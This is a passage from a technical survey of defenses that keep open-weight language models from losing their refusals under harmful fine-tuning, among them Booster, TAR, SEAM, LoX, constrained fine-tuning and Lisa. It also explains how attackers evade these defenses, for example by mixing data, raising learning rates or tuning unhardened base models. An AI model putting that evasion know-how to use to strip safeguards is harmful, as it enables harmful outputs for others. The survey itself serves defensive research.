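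$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here $X$ is harmful text, $Z$ is the activations it produces, and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is standard Gaussian noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. If the distribution of activations matched the noise perfectly, the activations would contain no information about the text that produced them. Rosati and colleagues have only samples of activations, so they replace KL with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples directly, and apply it layer by layer.

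Making the model bad at predicting harmful answers is not enough without the noise, because its earlier layers can still contain everything needed to produce them. A few steps of fine-tuning then reconnect those layers to the output. Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by leaving out the noise term. After their strongest attack, which used 10,000 harmful examples and the highest learning rate, the average harmfulness score was 0.77, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.73. With the noise term, it was 0.12.

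This is good evidence that the noise term helps, at least in their setup. But in the *Booster* experiments, Huang and colleagues got very little benefit from RepNoise. They suggested that harmful fine-tuning can sometimes rebuild the activations the defense had scrambled. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how likely the attacker is to reach harmful weights in a given number of steps.

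### Booster: penalizing a simulated harmful step

A developer who has harmful examples can also try out the attack during training and see how well it works. In the look-ahead template, already described, the loss depends partly on $\theta'$, the weights after a short simulated attack. Booster uses the shortest possible attack, a single step, and minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda \left( h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right).$$

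The alignment loss $f(w)$ is the average loss on pairs of harmful questions and refusals. The harmful loss $h(w)$ is the average loss on harmful questions with harmful answers. Its gradient $\nabla h(w)$ points in the direction that raises this loss fastest, so an attacker moves the opposite way. Dividing the gradient by its length $\|\nabla h(w)\|$ fixes the step size at $\alpha$. The bracketed term is the amount by which one such step lowers the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the developer penalizes that drop.

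An example with one weight shows what the penalty measures. Suppose the harmful loss is $h(w) = (w-3)^2/2$, so that the model fits harmful answers best at $w = 3$. At $w = 0$ the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is $-3$. After division by its length the gradient is $-1$, so a step of $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the weight to 0.1:

$$h(0) - h(0.1) = 4.5 - \frac{2.9^2}{2} = 4.5 - 4.205 = 0.295$$

At the flatter point $w = 2$, the gradient is $-1$. The same step moves the weight to 2.1 and lowers the loss by only 0.095, from 0.5 to 0.405. Booster's penalty is about a third as large there.

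But $w = 2$ is hardly a safer place to start, because the model already fits harmful answers much better there than at $w = 0$. The penalty depends on how quickly the harmful loss falls, not on how high it is, so on this curve the penalty alone would push the weight toward 3. Only the alignment loss $f$ would hold it back. There are signs of something similar in real models. Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with Booster had a lower harmful loss at the start of fine-tuning than an ordinarily aligned model. Its loss then fell much more slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was higher than the ordinarily aligned model's.

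Nor does a small drop in one step limit what many steps can do. On a simple bowl-shaped curve like the one above, the first step achieves the most, so ten steps can lower the loss by at most ten times the first drop. The loss of a neural network need not have that shape. Imagine a harmful loss that starts at 4.5, falls with a slope of 0.1 until $w = 0.5$, and then falls with a slope of 3:

| Steps of size 0.1 | Weight | Harmful loss | Total drop |
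|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.45 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 4.15 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.95 | 1.55 |

Booster's penalty at the starting point would be 0.01, but ten steps lower the loss by 155 times that amount. Zloczower and colleagues draw a similar curve to illustrate how blocking defenses might fail, though they say this is only one possible mechanism.

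The flat stretch does slow tuning somewhat. In an ordinary tuning job, the length of a step depends on the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step on the flat part would be only 0.01 long and crossing it would take 50 steps. An attacker with the weights can cross it in fewer steps by raising the learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer Huang and colleagues used for their tuning jobs, also rescales steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so a gentle slope may slow it less than in this calculation.

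Booster computes three gradients for each update: one of the alignment loss, one of the harmful loss at the current weights, and one of the harmful loss after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, because the simulated step itself depends on the weights. These are too expensive for a model with billions of weights, so Booster leaves them out and uses

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h(w'_t)\big)\right),$$

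where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w'_t$ is the weights after the simulated step.

The defense is sensitive to its settings. In the standard test with 100 harmful examples among 1,000, a simulated step of 0.1 gave a harmful score of 8.3, but a step of 0.5 gave 72.4, far worse than no defense. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 lowered the score to 5.2, but raising it to 100 gave 77.2. Huang and colleagues think that too large a step no longer resembles real tuning, and that too large a penalty weight stops the model from learning to refuse in the first place.

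### TAR: simulating a longer attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, look much further ahead. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. It begins with a model that already has some ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

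The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the simulated attacks, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that one of them produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe on $D_{\text{TR}}$, a set of harmful examples that the simulated attacker did not train on. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, computed on ordinary text $D_{\text{retain}}$, combines the prediction loss with a penalty for moving the activations away from those of the model before this training began. The two $\lambda$ values weight the two losses.

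The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacker's own loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few attack steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. This is the same weakness as in the Booster example, but in a longer simulation. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar loss while developing Booster, their model collapsed into repeating a single word.

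For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy in the model's next-token predictions after the attack. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, which means it has learned nothing useful from the attacker's text. With this loss, the defense eventually held throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, TAR uses pairs of answers, one a refusal and one harmful, and trains the attacked model to prefer the refusal.

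TAR also avoids second derivatives by treating the change made by the attack as fixed when it computes the defender's gradient. It saves further time by using many points along one 64-step attack instead of running a separate attack for each length.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made the protection last longer. They varied the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps. In each case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before dropping, and it dropped later when the simulation had been longer. With the 64-step version, the loss never fell below 7, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. Protection can therefore last well beyond the simulated length, although other researchers later found that it was sensitive to details of the attack as minor as the random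 seed.

The kind of attack matters as much as its length. Early versions of TAR failed when the attacker trained first on ordinary text and then on biology text. Adding a 64-step version of that sequence to the simulations lowered the attacked model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Developers can fix a weakness this way only after they have found it.

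The biology version of TAR also cut accuracy on unrelated knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. With a smaller $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, this accuracy fell only to 62.5%, but the average accuracy on dangerous topics after an attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

### Making harmful training destructive

CTRAP, the self-destruction defense, shares Booster's template. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in response to ordinary dialogue.

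In the one-weight example, Booster penalizes the released weight $w = 0$ if harmful loss is much lower at 0.1, whereas CTRAP penalizes it if the model at 0.1 still answers ordinary questions. CTRAP's training therefore has to make the model's ability drop sharply very close to the released weights, but only in the direction of harmful training. If ability also drops in other directions, a customer who fine-tunes on harmless data may damage the model too. If the drop covers too narrow a range of directions, an attacker whose data moves the weights in a slightly different direction may avoid it.

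SEAM and SDD belong to the fourth template, which does without a simulated attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

The coupling term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ links progress on the harmful dataset $D_h$ to worse performance on ordinary examples $D_c$. SEAM does this by training the two gradients to point in opposing directions. Write $g_h$ for the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ for the gradient of the capability loss. A small harmful step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the capability loss by approximately

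$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta g_h) - \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

If the gradients oppose each other, their dot product $g_h \cdot g_c$ is negative and the capability loss goes up. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.8$. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the capability loss by about 0.08.

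By the same arithmetic, an attacker might get around the trap by giving equal weight to harmful and ordinary examples, and so following $g_h + g_c$. The same step then lowers both losses by about 0.02, so the attacker progresses at a fifth of the speed but the model doesn't lose ability. A customer whose data is 90% ordinary would follow something closer to $0.1 g_h + 0.9 g_c$, which at first raises the harmful loss by about 0.06. SEAM might therefore protect a careless customer fairly well, while a deliberate attacker could get around it by adjusting the mixture. These figures hold only near the released weights and assume that the customer's task resembles $D_c$. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss directly, which should make the attacker's job harder than in this example.

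SDD creates the coupling by training the model on harmful questions paired with fluent, harmless, but unrelated answers. A question about making a weapon might be paired with a recipe for bread. An attacker has to undo this training to make the model harmful, and the developer hopes that doing so also damages the model's general ability to follow instructions. It isn't obvious why it would, since learning to answer the question asked usually makes a model useful. SDD's success therefore depends heavily on how the model represents the mismatched pairs, which the loss doesn't directly control.

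### Changing the disturbance: OASIS

Two methods from 2026 return to the disturbances that Vaccine introduced. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, argue that the disturbances in existing defenses often point in directions that conflict with the harmful gradient. In their view, training under such disturbances can accidentally help the model learn harmful features. OASIS therefore makes the disturbance orthogonal to the harmful gradient, meaning at right angles to it. For a disturbance $\epsilon$ and a harmful gradient $g_h$, the standard formula is

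$$\epsilon_{\perp} = \epsilon - \frac{\epsilon \cdot g_h}{\|g_h\|^2}\, g_h.$$

If $\epsilon = (3, 4)$ and the harmful gradient points along the first axis, the result is $(0, 4)$. The operation removes the part of the disturbance along the harmful direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

Like *Targeted Vaccine*, OASIS concentrates on the layers most important for safety, but selects them adaptively. Tang and colleagues tested it with four models on SST2, GSM8K and the news-classification task AGNews, and reported harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defenses.

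*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine's disturbance with Booster's simulated step in a method called VaccineBooster. The rationale is that Vaccine changes the activations, while Booster changes how the weights respond to a harmful gradient. Huang and colleagues had already tried this combination in *Booster*. In a test with only 500 alignment examples, it lowered the average harmful score from 45.1 with Booster alone to 41.2, but required one more pass through the network for each update.

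VaccineBooster and OASIS rest on different views of what a disturbance does. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* justifies Vaccine's disturbance by saying it covers exactly the area a harmful tuning step would explore. "Exactly" seems too strong, because the shift that most damages refusals need not be the shift that harmful training produces. OASIS, by contrast, deliberately removes the harmful direction from the disturbance. Tang and colleagues' results favor removing it, but they do not show that a model trained this way can withstand a large move in that direction.

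### Data and computation

The methods differ most in whether they need harmful answers and in how many gradients they compute for each update. The hours and memory below come from *Booster* (Huang et al.), which compared methods by aligning Llama-2-7B with LoRA. Ordinary alignment took 0.54 hours and used 49.3 GB of memory. The table's entries for CTRAP, SEAM, SDD and OASIS are inferred from their designs.

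| Method | Data | Gradients for each update | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus filtering | Pre-training corpus; labeled documents for the classifier | Only those of normal pre-training | Under 1% extra, within a full pre-training run |
| Vaccine | Alignment dataset | Alignment loss, first for activations and then for weights | 1.06 hours, 50.5 GB |
| RepNoise | Harmful and harmless examples | Three-part loss, with the noise term at each layer | 2.69 hours, 72.5 GB |
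| Booster | Alignment and harmful datasets | Alignment loss; harmful loss before and after one step | 1.86 hours, 57.9 GB |
| TAR | Separate harmful sets for attack and defense; ordinary text; answer pairs if the aim is refusal | 64 attack steps, plus the defender's loss at points along them | Eight 80 GB GPUs for an 8-billion-weight model |
| CTRAP | Alignment data, harmful dataset, ordinary dialogue | Alignment loss; harmful loss for one step; collapse loss after it | Probably similar to Booster |
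| SEAM | Refusals, harmful dataset, ordinary examples | Harmful and capability losses, plus a way to change the angle between their gradients | Several passes; second derivatives unless approximated |
| SDD | Harmful questions with unrelated harmless answers | Ordinary prediction loss | Close to ordinary fine-tuning |
| OASIS | Alignment and harmful datasets | Alignment loss for the disturbance; harmful loss for the projection | Extra gradients, partly offset by training fewer layers |

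Vaccine takes about twice as long as ordinary alignment, Booster about three and a half times as long, and RepNoise about five times as long. TAR requires much more computation. Its 750 updates for dangerous knowledge involve about 48,000 simulated attack steps, compared with about 10,000 in Booster's default run, and each TAR step updates all the model's weights rather than a small LoRA adapter.

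The need for harmful data may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Booster uses 5,000 harmful examples by default, but in Huang and colleagues' test, 50 were enough to lower the harmful score to 5.1. With 20, the defense failed and the score was 54.0. A developer could write 50 examples in an afternoon, though they would still have to resemble the attacker's.

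## Whether alignment-stage defenses need the original alignment run

The name "alignment-stage defense" suggests that only a model's developer can use one, because only the developer carries out the original alignment run. But a defense could need that run in three different senses:

- Nobody can apply it without the run, perhaps because it depends on data that only the developer has.
- Its inventors designed it as part of an alignment run, but other people can apply it to a finished model.
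- Anyone can apply it, but it protects people only if they obtain the hardened copy of the model, and the developer decides which copy most people download.

Whether a defense needs the original alignment run matters most to a host of open-weight models. If the defense can't be applied without that run, the host can't use it. If its inventors only assumed such a run, the host can try the defense on the released model and see how well it works. If the defense protects only the copies it is applied to, the host can protect its own customers but not people who download the original model.

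### Where the inventors started

Huang and colleagues list the starting models of ten alignment-stage defenses for text models, including the five counted earlier. Seven started from a base model and three from a chat model. Two other groups later applied eight of the ten to chat models that anyone can download.

| Defense | Inventors started from | Zloczower and colleagues applied it to four chat models | Hossain and colleagues applied it to two chat models |
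|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Base model | Yes | No |
| Targeted Vaccine | Base model | No | Yes |
| Booster | Base model | Yes | Yes |
| CTRAP | Base model | Yes | No |
| VAA | Base model | Yes | No |
| CTRL | Base model | No | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Base model | No | No |
| RepNoise | Chat model | No | No |
| TAR | Chat model | No | Yes |
| RSN-Tune | Chat model | No | Yes |

CTRL and Pharmacist work by choosing the alignment data carefully. RSN-Tune trains only the neurons that matter for refusing but not for general ability.

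The three methods that started from a chat model don't require the original alignment run. The seven that started from a base model aren't evidence that it is needed, because researchers who download the Llama-2-7B base model don't have Meta's alignment run and carry out a small one of their own. In the survey's experiments, this meant training a LoRA update on 1,000 examples from a public dataset, in 50 passes. Anyone with the base weights and a suitable GPU could do the same.

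The choice of a base model also partly reflects the habits of one group. Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, also co-wrote Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP. One reason the group used base models is that they wanted to track how the loss on the alignment data changed while a customer's job was running, which required knowing what that data was. This is a good reason to start an experiment from a base model, but it doesn't mean the defense would fail on a chat model.

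### Hardening a finished chat model

A host would usually rather harden the chat model than start from the base model, because a small alignment run would not reproduce everything else the developer taught the chat model, such as following complicated instructions. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that defenses built into alignment cannot be used on models already aligned at high cost. Later experiments contradict this, at least if "used" means that the training runs and produces a working model.

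Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They produced 24 hardened models without any model developer's alignment data or training code. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to forget something and keep it forgotten when its weights shift slightly. The group used the inventors' code where they could and converted their own data to fit it. They took harmful questions and answers from the public BeaverTails dataset and ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the refusals. SAM-unlearning took the most work because its inventors had used it to remove knowledge about biological weapons, and the group had to adapt it to harmful answers in general.

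The training objectives of these defenses don't require a particular starting model, which makes it easier to apply them after the original alignment run. Booster, for example, adds to an ordinary alignment loss a penalty on how much a step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the model's loss on harmful data. A chat model already refuses most harmful requests, so its alignment loss starts low and training can mostly reduce the penalty.

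BeaverTails and Alpaca are public, but their licenses allow only non-commercial use, and the published code for VAA and CTRAP has no license file. University researchers can work within these limits. A commercial host would probably have to write or buy its own examples and reimplement some of the methods. That would add significant work and expense, but it is unrelated to whether the host has access to the alignment run.

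The settings may not carry over either. CTRL originally used 50 training passes through the data. When Hossain and colleagues reimplemented it, 50 passes made the model forget much of what it had known, so they cut the number to five.

It is harder to tell whether a defense protects less when someone adds it to a finished model. Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they hardened a Llama base model and two chat models. The defenses mostly failed on all three, so starting from a chat model was not the main problem. TAR helped slightly on the Llama chat model but not at all on the base model. Against a much weaker attack, a carefully tuned Booster worked far better on Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, than on the Llama base model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it is some evidence against the idea that Booster works only as part of a model's first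 alignment run.

### LoX: extending the change that alignment made

LoX (low-rank extrapolation) makes use of the original alignment run without repeating it. It needs only the weights before and after alignment. For each weight matrix, it first computes the change that alignment made:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

A standard procedure called singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta W$ into a sum of simple matrices, each with its own direction and size, and orders them from largest to smallest. LoX enlarges the $k$ largest parts and leaves the rest alone:

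$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{chat}} + \alpha \, U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta W$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ main directions of the change, so $U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta W$ is the part of the change that lies along them. The number $\alpha$ sets how far LoX extends that part. Suppose alignment moved a matrix by 4 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX adds 5 units in the main direction, for a total of 9, and leaves the smaller change at 1.

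The method is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens refusals by counteracting the change alignment made along its main directions. To test this, Perin and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with four different amounts of data and fine-tuned each model on GSM8K math problems. They then measured how much of the total change from the base model still lay along those directions. This share fell in all four models, and those that kept more of it generally stayed safer. If the hypothesis is right, enlarging the change along these directions leaves more for fine-tuning to undo.

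To choose $k$, they rebuilt the aligned model from the base weights plus only the largest parts of the change. They looked for the smallest number of parts that brought the attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer) to within one percentage point of the aligned model's. In their main experiment, six parts per matrix were enough, though a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096.

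With these settings, LoX lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 9% after tuning on Pure Bad, a small set of openly harmful examples, and from 52% to 7% after tuning on the ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset. LoX was less effective against identity shifting, an attack that trains the model to adopt an obedient persona, where the rate fell from 84.3% to 42.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by only 0.6 points. But when Perin and colleagues tuned on GSM8K with a higher learning rate, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it after the first and sixth passes, and less safe after the second.

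A host can use LoX without access to the alignment run, but the result depends on how good that run was, because LoX extends the change that alignment made to the weights and can only strengthen what that training put there. On a Llama model aligned with 65,600 examples, LoX halved the success rate of identity-shifting attacks. On one aligned with 22,500 examples, it raised the success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%.

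These experiments also differ from a host's situation. In the main experiments, Perin and colleagues aligned the models themselves, with a single round of preference training meant to make them safer. The difference between a commercial chat model and its base model also includes what the developer taught it about following instructions, writing style and perhaps reasoning. The largest parts of that difference may have little to do with refusing, and enlarging them could distort the model. Distortion was already a problem in the simpler case, where the group had to lower $\alpha$ to 0.5 for one Mistral model because larger values produced nonsense. A host should therefore test LoX on the specific chat model it serves before relying on it.

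Another difficulty is that a host cannot compute the difference between the two sets of weights if the developer has published only the chat model. If the developer has also published the base model, anyone can download a model that never learned to refuse. Perin and colleagues similarly note that a negative $\alpha$ would weaken a model's refusals, but a person who can apply it must already have an unaligned model. For the same reason, LoX offers limited protection against malicious downloaders once the base model is public. It is more useful to a developer that keeps the base model private, or to a host whose customers can tune only the hardened copy.

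### What the developer can do better

The developer still has the advantage of holding the real alignment data, which may matter more for keeping a model useful than for teaching it to refuse. When Hossain and colleagues tested CTRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's score on a knowledge test fell sharply. The score also fell sharply when they trained the model on a mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails without CTRL's selection. The model had started to copy the answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the question. In this case, the substitute data seems to have caused the drop, not the defense. A developer could harden the model with the same high-quality data that originally made it useful.

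Private data may also make refusals harder to undo. Huang and colleagues report that Hsiung found refusals to be more fragile when the customer's data resembles the alignment data, and that more varied alignment data should help. A host that relies on a well-known public dataset is more vulnerable because an attacker can read the dataset and upload something similar.

The developer can also go beyond supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and use preference training. Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers use preference training where they can, because it works better and is of more practical interest, but it needs far more computing power. Most published defenses build on supervised training, although TAR's version for refusals is an exception that uses pairs of answers. A developer equipped for large-scale preference training could therefore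 try methods that university groups cannot easily test. The advantage is not yet proven, since there is little evidence on how Vaccine or Booster would behave inside a full commercial alignment process.

The order of training could also cause problems. Developers often continue to train a model after it has learned to refuse, for example to improve its coding, and this extra fine-tuning might weaken a hardened model's defense before any customer fine-tunes it. Applying the defense near the end of training would be safest, but the developer would then be hardening a nearly finished chat model, much as a host would, though with better data.

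Hardening a model takes less total work if the developer does it, but the saving is not always large. A host also needs to harden a model only once, however many customers fine-tune it, but every host has to repeat the work for every new release. Booster takes only a couple of hours to train on a small model, though finding good settings takes longer. To tune a defense for one model, Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 versions of an attack to find the strongest, then through 30 versions of the defense to find the one that best resisted it. They then searched again for the strongest attacks against the hardened model. The effort was worthwhile, because in five of six cases the tuned defense reduced the model's ability less than the default settings did. A developer could do this once and publish the result. Sharing the work would save much more for TAR, which needs eight large GPUs.

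### Which copy people obtain

The developer's biggest advantage is that it decides which version of the model to release. A host can download a chat model, harden it with Booster and offer fine-tuning only on the hardened copy, so all its customers get whatever protection Booster gives. But the original is still online. Another host may offer it without any hardening, and a person who wants a model that answers harmful questions will download the original instead of using the first host's version.

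The host could also publish its hardened copy, as some researchers have done. Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of different defenses. A careful business that wants to tune a model on its own data might well choose a hardened copy. A malicious downloader has no reason to, and most other people will probably take the official release because they know and trust it.

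An alignment-stage defense needs the developer in the sense that only the developer can harden the official copy before release. This protects only the models the developer has hardened. Earlier releases stay in circulation because nobody can recall published weights. An attacker can also avoid the defense by fine-tuning an unhardened base model published alongside the chat model. Hossain and colleagues found that, under malicious attacks, undefended base and chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights differed little in average harmfulness. Training a base model to refuse would defeat the purpose of releasing one, so filtering its pre-training corpus is the more natural protection.

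If someone discovers a new attack, a closed vendor or a host can replace the copy its customers tune with a better-protected one. An open-weight developer can publish a new version but can't make people switch to it.

### Disputed labels

Surveys disagree on whether SDD is an alignment-stage defense. Huang and colleagues classify it as one, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists it among safeguards that act during fine-tuning, even though the same passage describes it as training the model pre-emptively. SDD does not require control over customers' tuning jobs, though that label might lead a developer to think it does. Both Zloczower and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues completed the SDD training before their attacks began. The confusion may come from the word "fine-tuning", because SDD is itself a kind of fine-tuning that the defender does in advance.

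The same survey makes the opposite choice for Lisa, which alternates between training on refusals and training on the customer's data. It groups Lisa with the alignment-stage defenses, but Huang and colleagues, who invented it, call it a fine-tuning-stage defense. Their label is more useful because Lisa can't run until the customer has supplied the data.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is harder to classify. Its training problem is the same as Vaccine's, but Huang and colleagues call it a post-fine-tuning defense, while Hossain and colleagues treat it as an alignment-stage defense. Huang and colleagues seem to have based their choice on how LAT's inventors tested it. They first trained a model on a mixture of good and bad examples and then used LAT to remove the bad behavior, whereas Vaccine's inventors applied the same kind of disturbance before any attack. The disagreement may also be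 partly about names, since Hossain and colleagues credit LAT to Casper's group in one place and to Sheshadri's in another. Sheshadri's group developed a targeted version, which looks for the disturbance most likely to bring out a particular harmful behavior and trains the model to resist it.

If the training problem is the same, a host could also run Vaccine on a model that a customer has already tuned. The host would have to pay for this training again for every customer, and it might undo some of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

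## What control of the customer's tuning job makes possible

A company that runs the customer's tuning job can see the uploaded data and intervene while the weights are changing, whereas a defender who hardens a model in advance has to guess what customers will upload.

A provider that controls the tuning job can change the customer's data, the loss and the gradients computed from it, settings such as the learning rate, and the prompt that accompanies each request to the tuned model. Most defenses need to change only one or two of these.

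### Protecting the first words of an answer

One way to keep a tuned model close to the original is to limit how much tuning can change the behavior that matters most for refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a very small part of the model's behavior, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-chat normally complied with about 1.5% of harmful requests, but when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

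They then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and tracked each position in the answer separately. The first few tokens had by far the largest losses and gradients, and the model's predictions changed most there. After only six fine-tuning steps, the model complied with 87.9% of the test requests.

Their defense, constrained fine-tuning, makes those first tokens harder to change. It replaces the usual loss with

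$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

$x$ is a question from the customer's data $D$, and $y_t$ is token $t$ of its answer. The model being trained gives that token the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the original chat model gives it $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss resists change at each position.

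The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary training gradient for each token multiplied by a weight. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{aligned}}$, the weight works out to $2/(1 + r^{\beta_t})$. It equals 1 at the start of the job, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the tuned model makes a token more likely than the original did. These are the weights once a token has become ten times as likely, with the values of $\beta_t$ that Qi and colleagues used:

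| Position in the answer | $\beta_t$ | Weight after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.89 |

By then, training has almost stopped changing the model's predictions for the second to fifth tokens, but it continues at nearly full strength on the rest of the answer.

In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. After an identity-shifting attack, the rates were 79.5% and 8.1%. Tuning on harmless dialogue summaries produced rates of 23.4% and 3.2%. The constrained loss reduced the summaries' quality score only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1, but it reduced accuracy on GSM8K more, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

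Constrained fine-tuning limits changes to the start of every answer in the uploaded data, so it should interfere most with tasks that have very short answers. When *Surgery* compared defenses on Llama3-8B-Instruct, constrained fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 87.8% on SST2, where the whole answer is "positive" or "negative". It slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K, where answers are several sentences long.

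To use this method, a provider needs to control the loss and have the chat model's probabilities for the customer's answers. The provider doesn't have to supply refusals or harmful examples, so a host could apply the method to any chat model whose weights it can download.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. It compares the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model give to each token on harmful questions, and picks the 50 tokens with the largest differences. The tuning job then constrains changes to those tokens. Like LoX, the method requires both the base and chat models.

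### Mixing refusals into the job

A provider can also add refusals to the customer's data, so that the model continues to be trained on them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred in their case, to a LLaMA model's instruction-tuning data made the model substantially safer. Other researchers call this method SafeInstr. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

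Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals into ordinary instruction data, which is easier than defending against an attack. In an upload of 1,000 examples, 3% would be about 30 refusals. If the upload also contained 100 harmful examples, they would outnumber the refusals by more than three to one.

Adding refusals to the tuning data also protects best against requests that look like the ones in the refusal data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added the 2,483 refusals from Bianchi's group to a GSM8K tuning job for Llama-2-7B-chat. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.25%. The refusals helped less against 100 requests that began like a school math problem and ended by asking for something harmful. The original model complied with 4 of these, the model tuned without the refusals complied with 22, and the model tuned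 with them complied with 14.

A provider has an advantage because it can see the customer's format and write refusals to match. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes Paraphrase, a method that does this, and suggests it may improve on ordinary mixing.

The survey also points out that a provider has to add more refusals as uploads get larger, which makes every job more expensive. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, avoid this by alternating between a refusal phase and a customer phase. Simple switching worked, but it became unstable and less safe when the refusal phase was too short. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving far from where the previous phase ended:

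$$\text{customer phase:}\quad \min_w \; f_{\text{user}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w_{\text{align}}\|^2$$

$$\text{refusal phase:}\quad \min_w \; f_{\text{align}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w_{\text{user}}\|^2$$

The losses $f_{\text{user}}$ and $f_{\text{align}}$ measure how well the model fits the customer's data and the refusals, respectively. The vectors $w_{\text{user}}$ and $w_{\text{align}}$ are the weights at the end of the last customer phase and the last refusal phase, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

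Suppose the model has a single weight, the customer's loss is $(w-4)^2/2$ and the refusal loss is $w^2/2$. If each phase runs until it can make no further progress, the weight eventually alternates between two values:

| $\rho$ | End of customer phase | End of refusal phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 2.11 | 1.89 |

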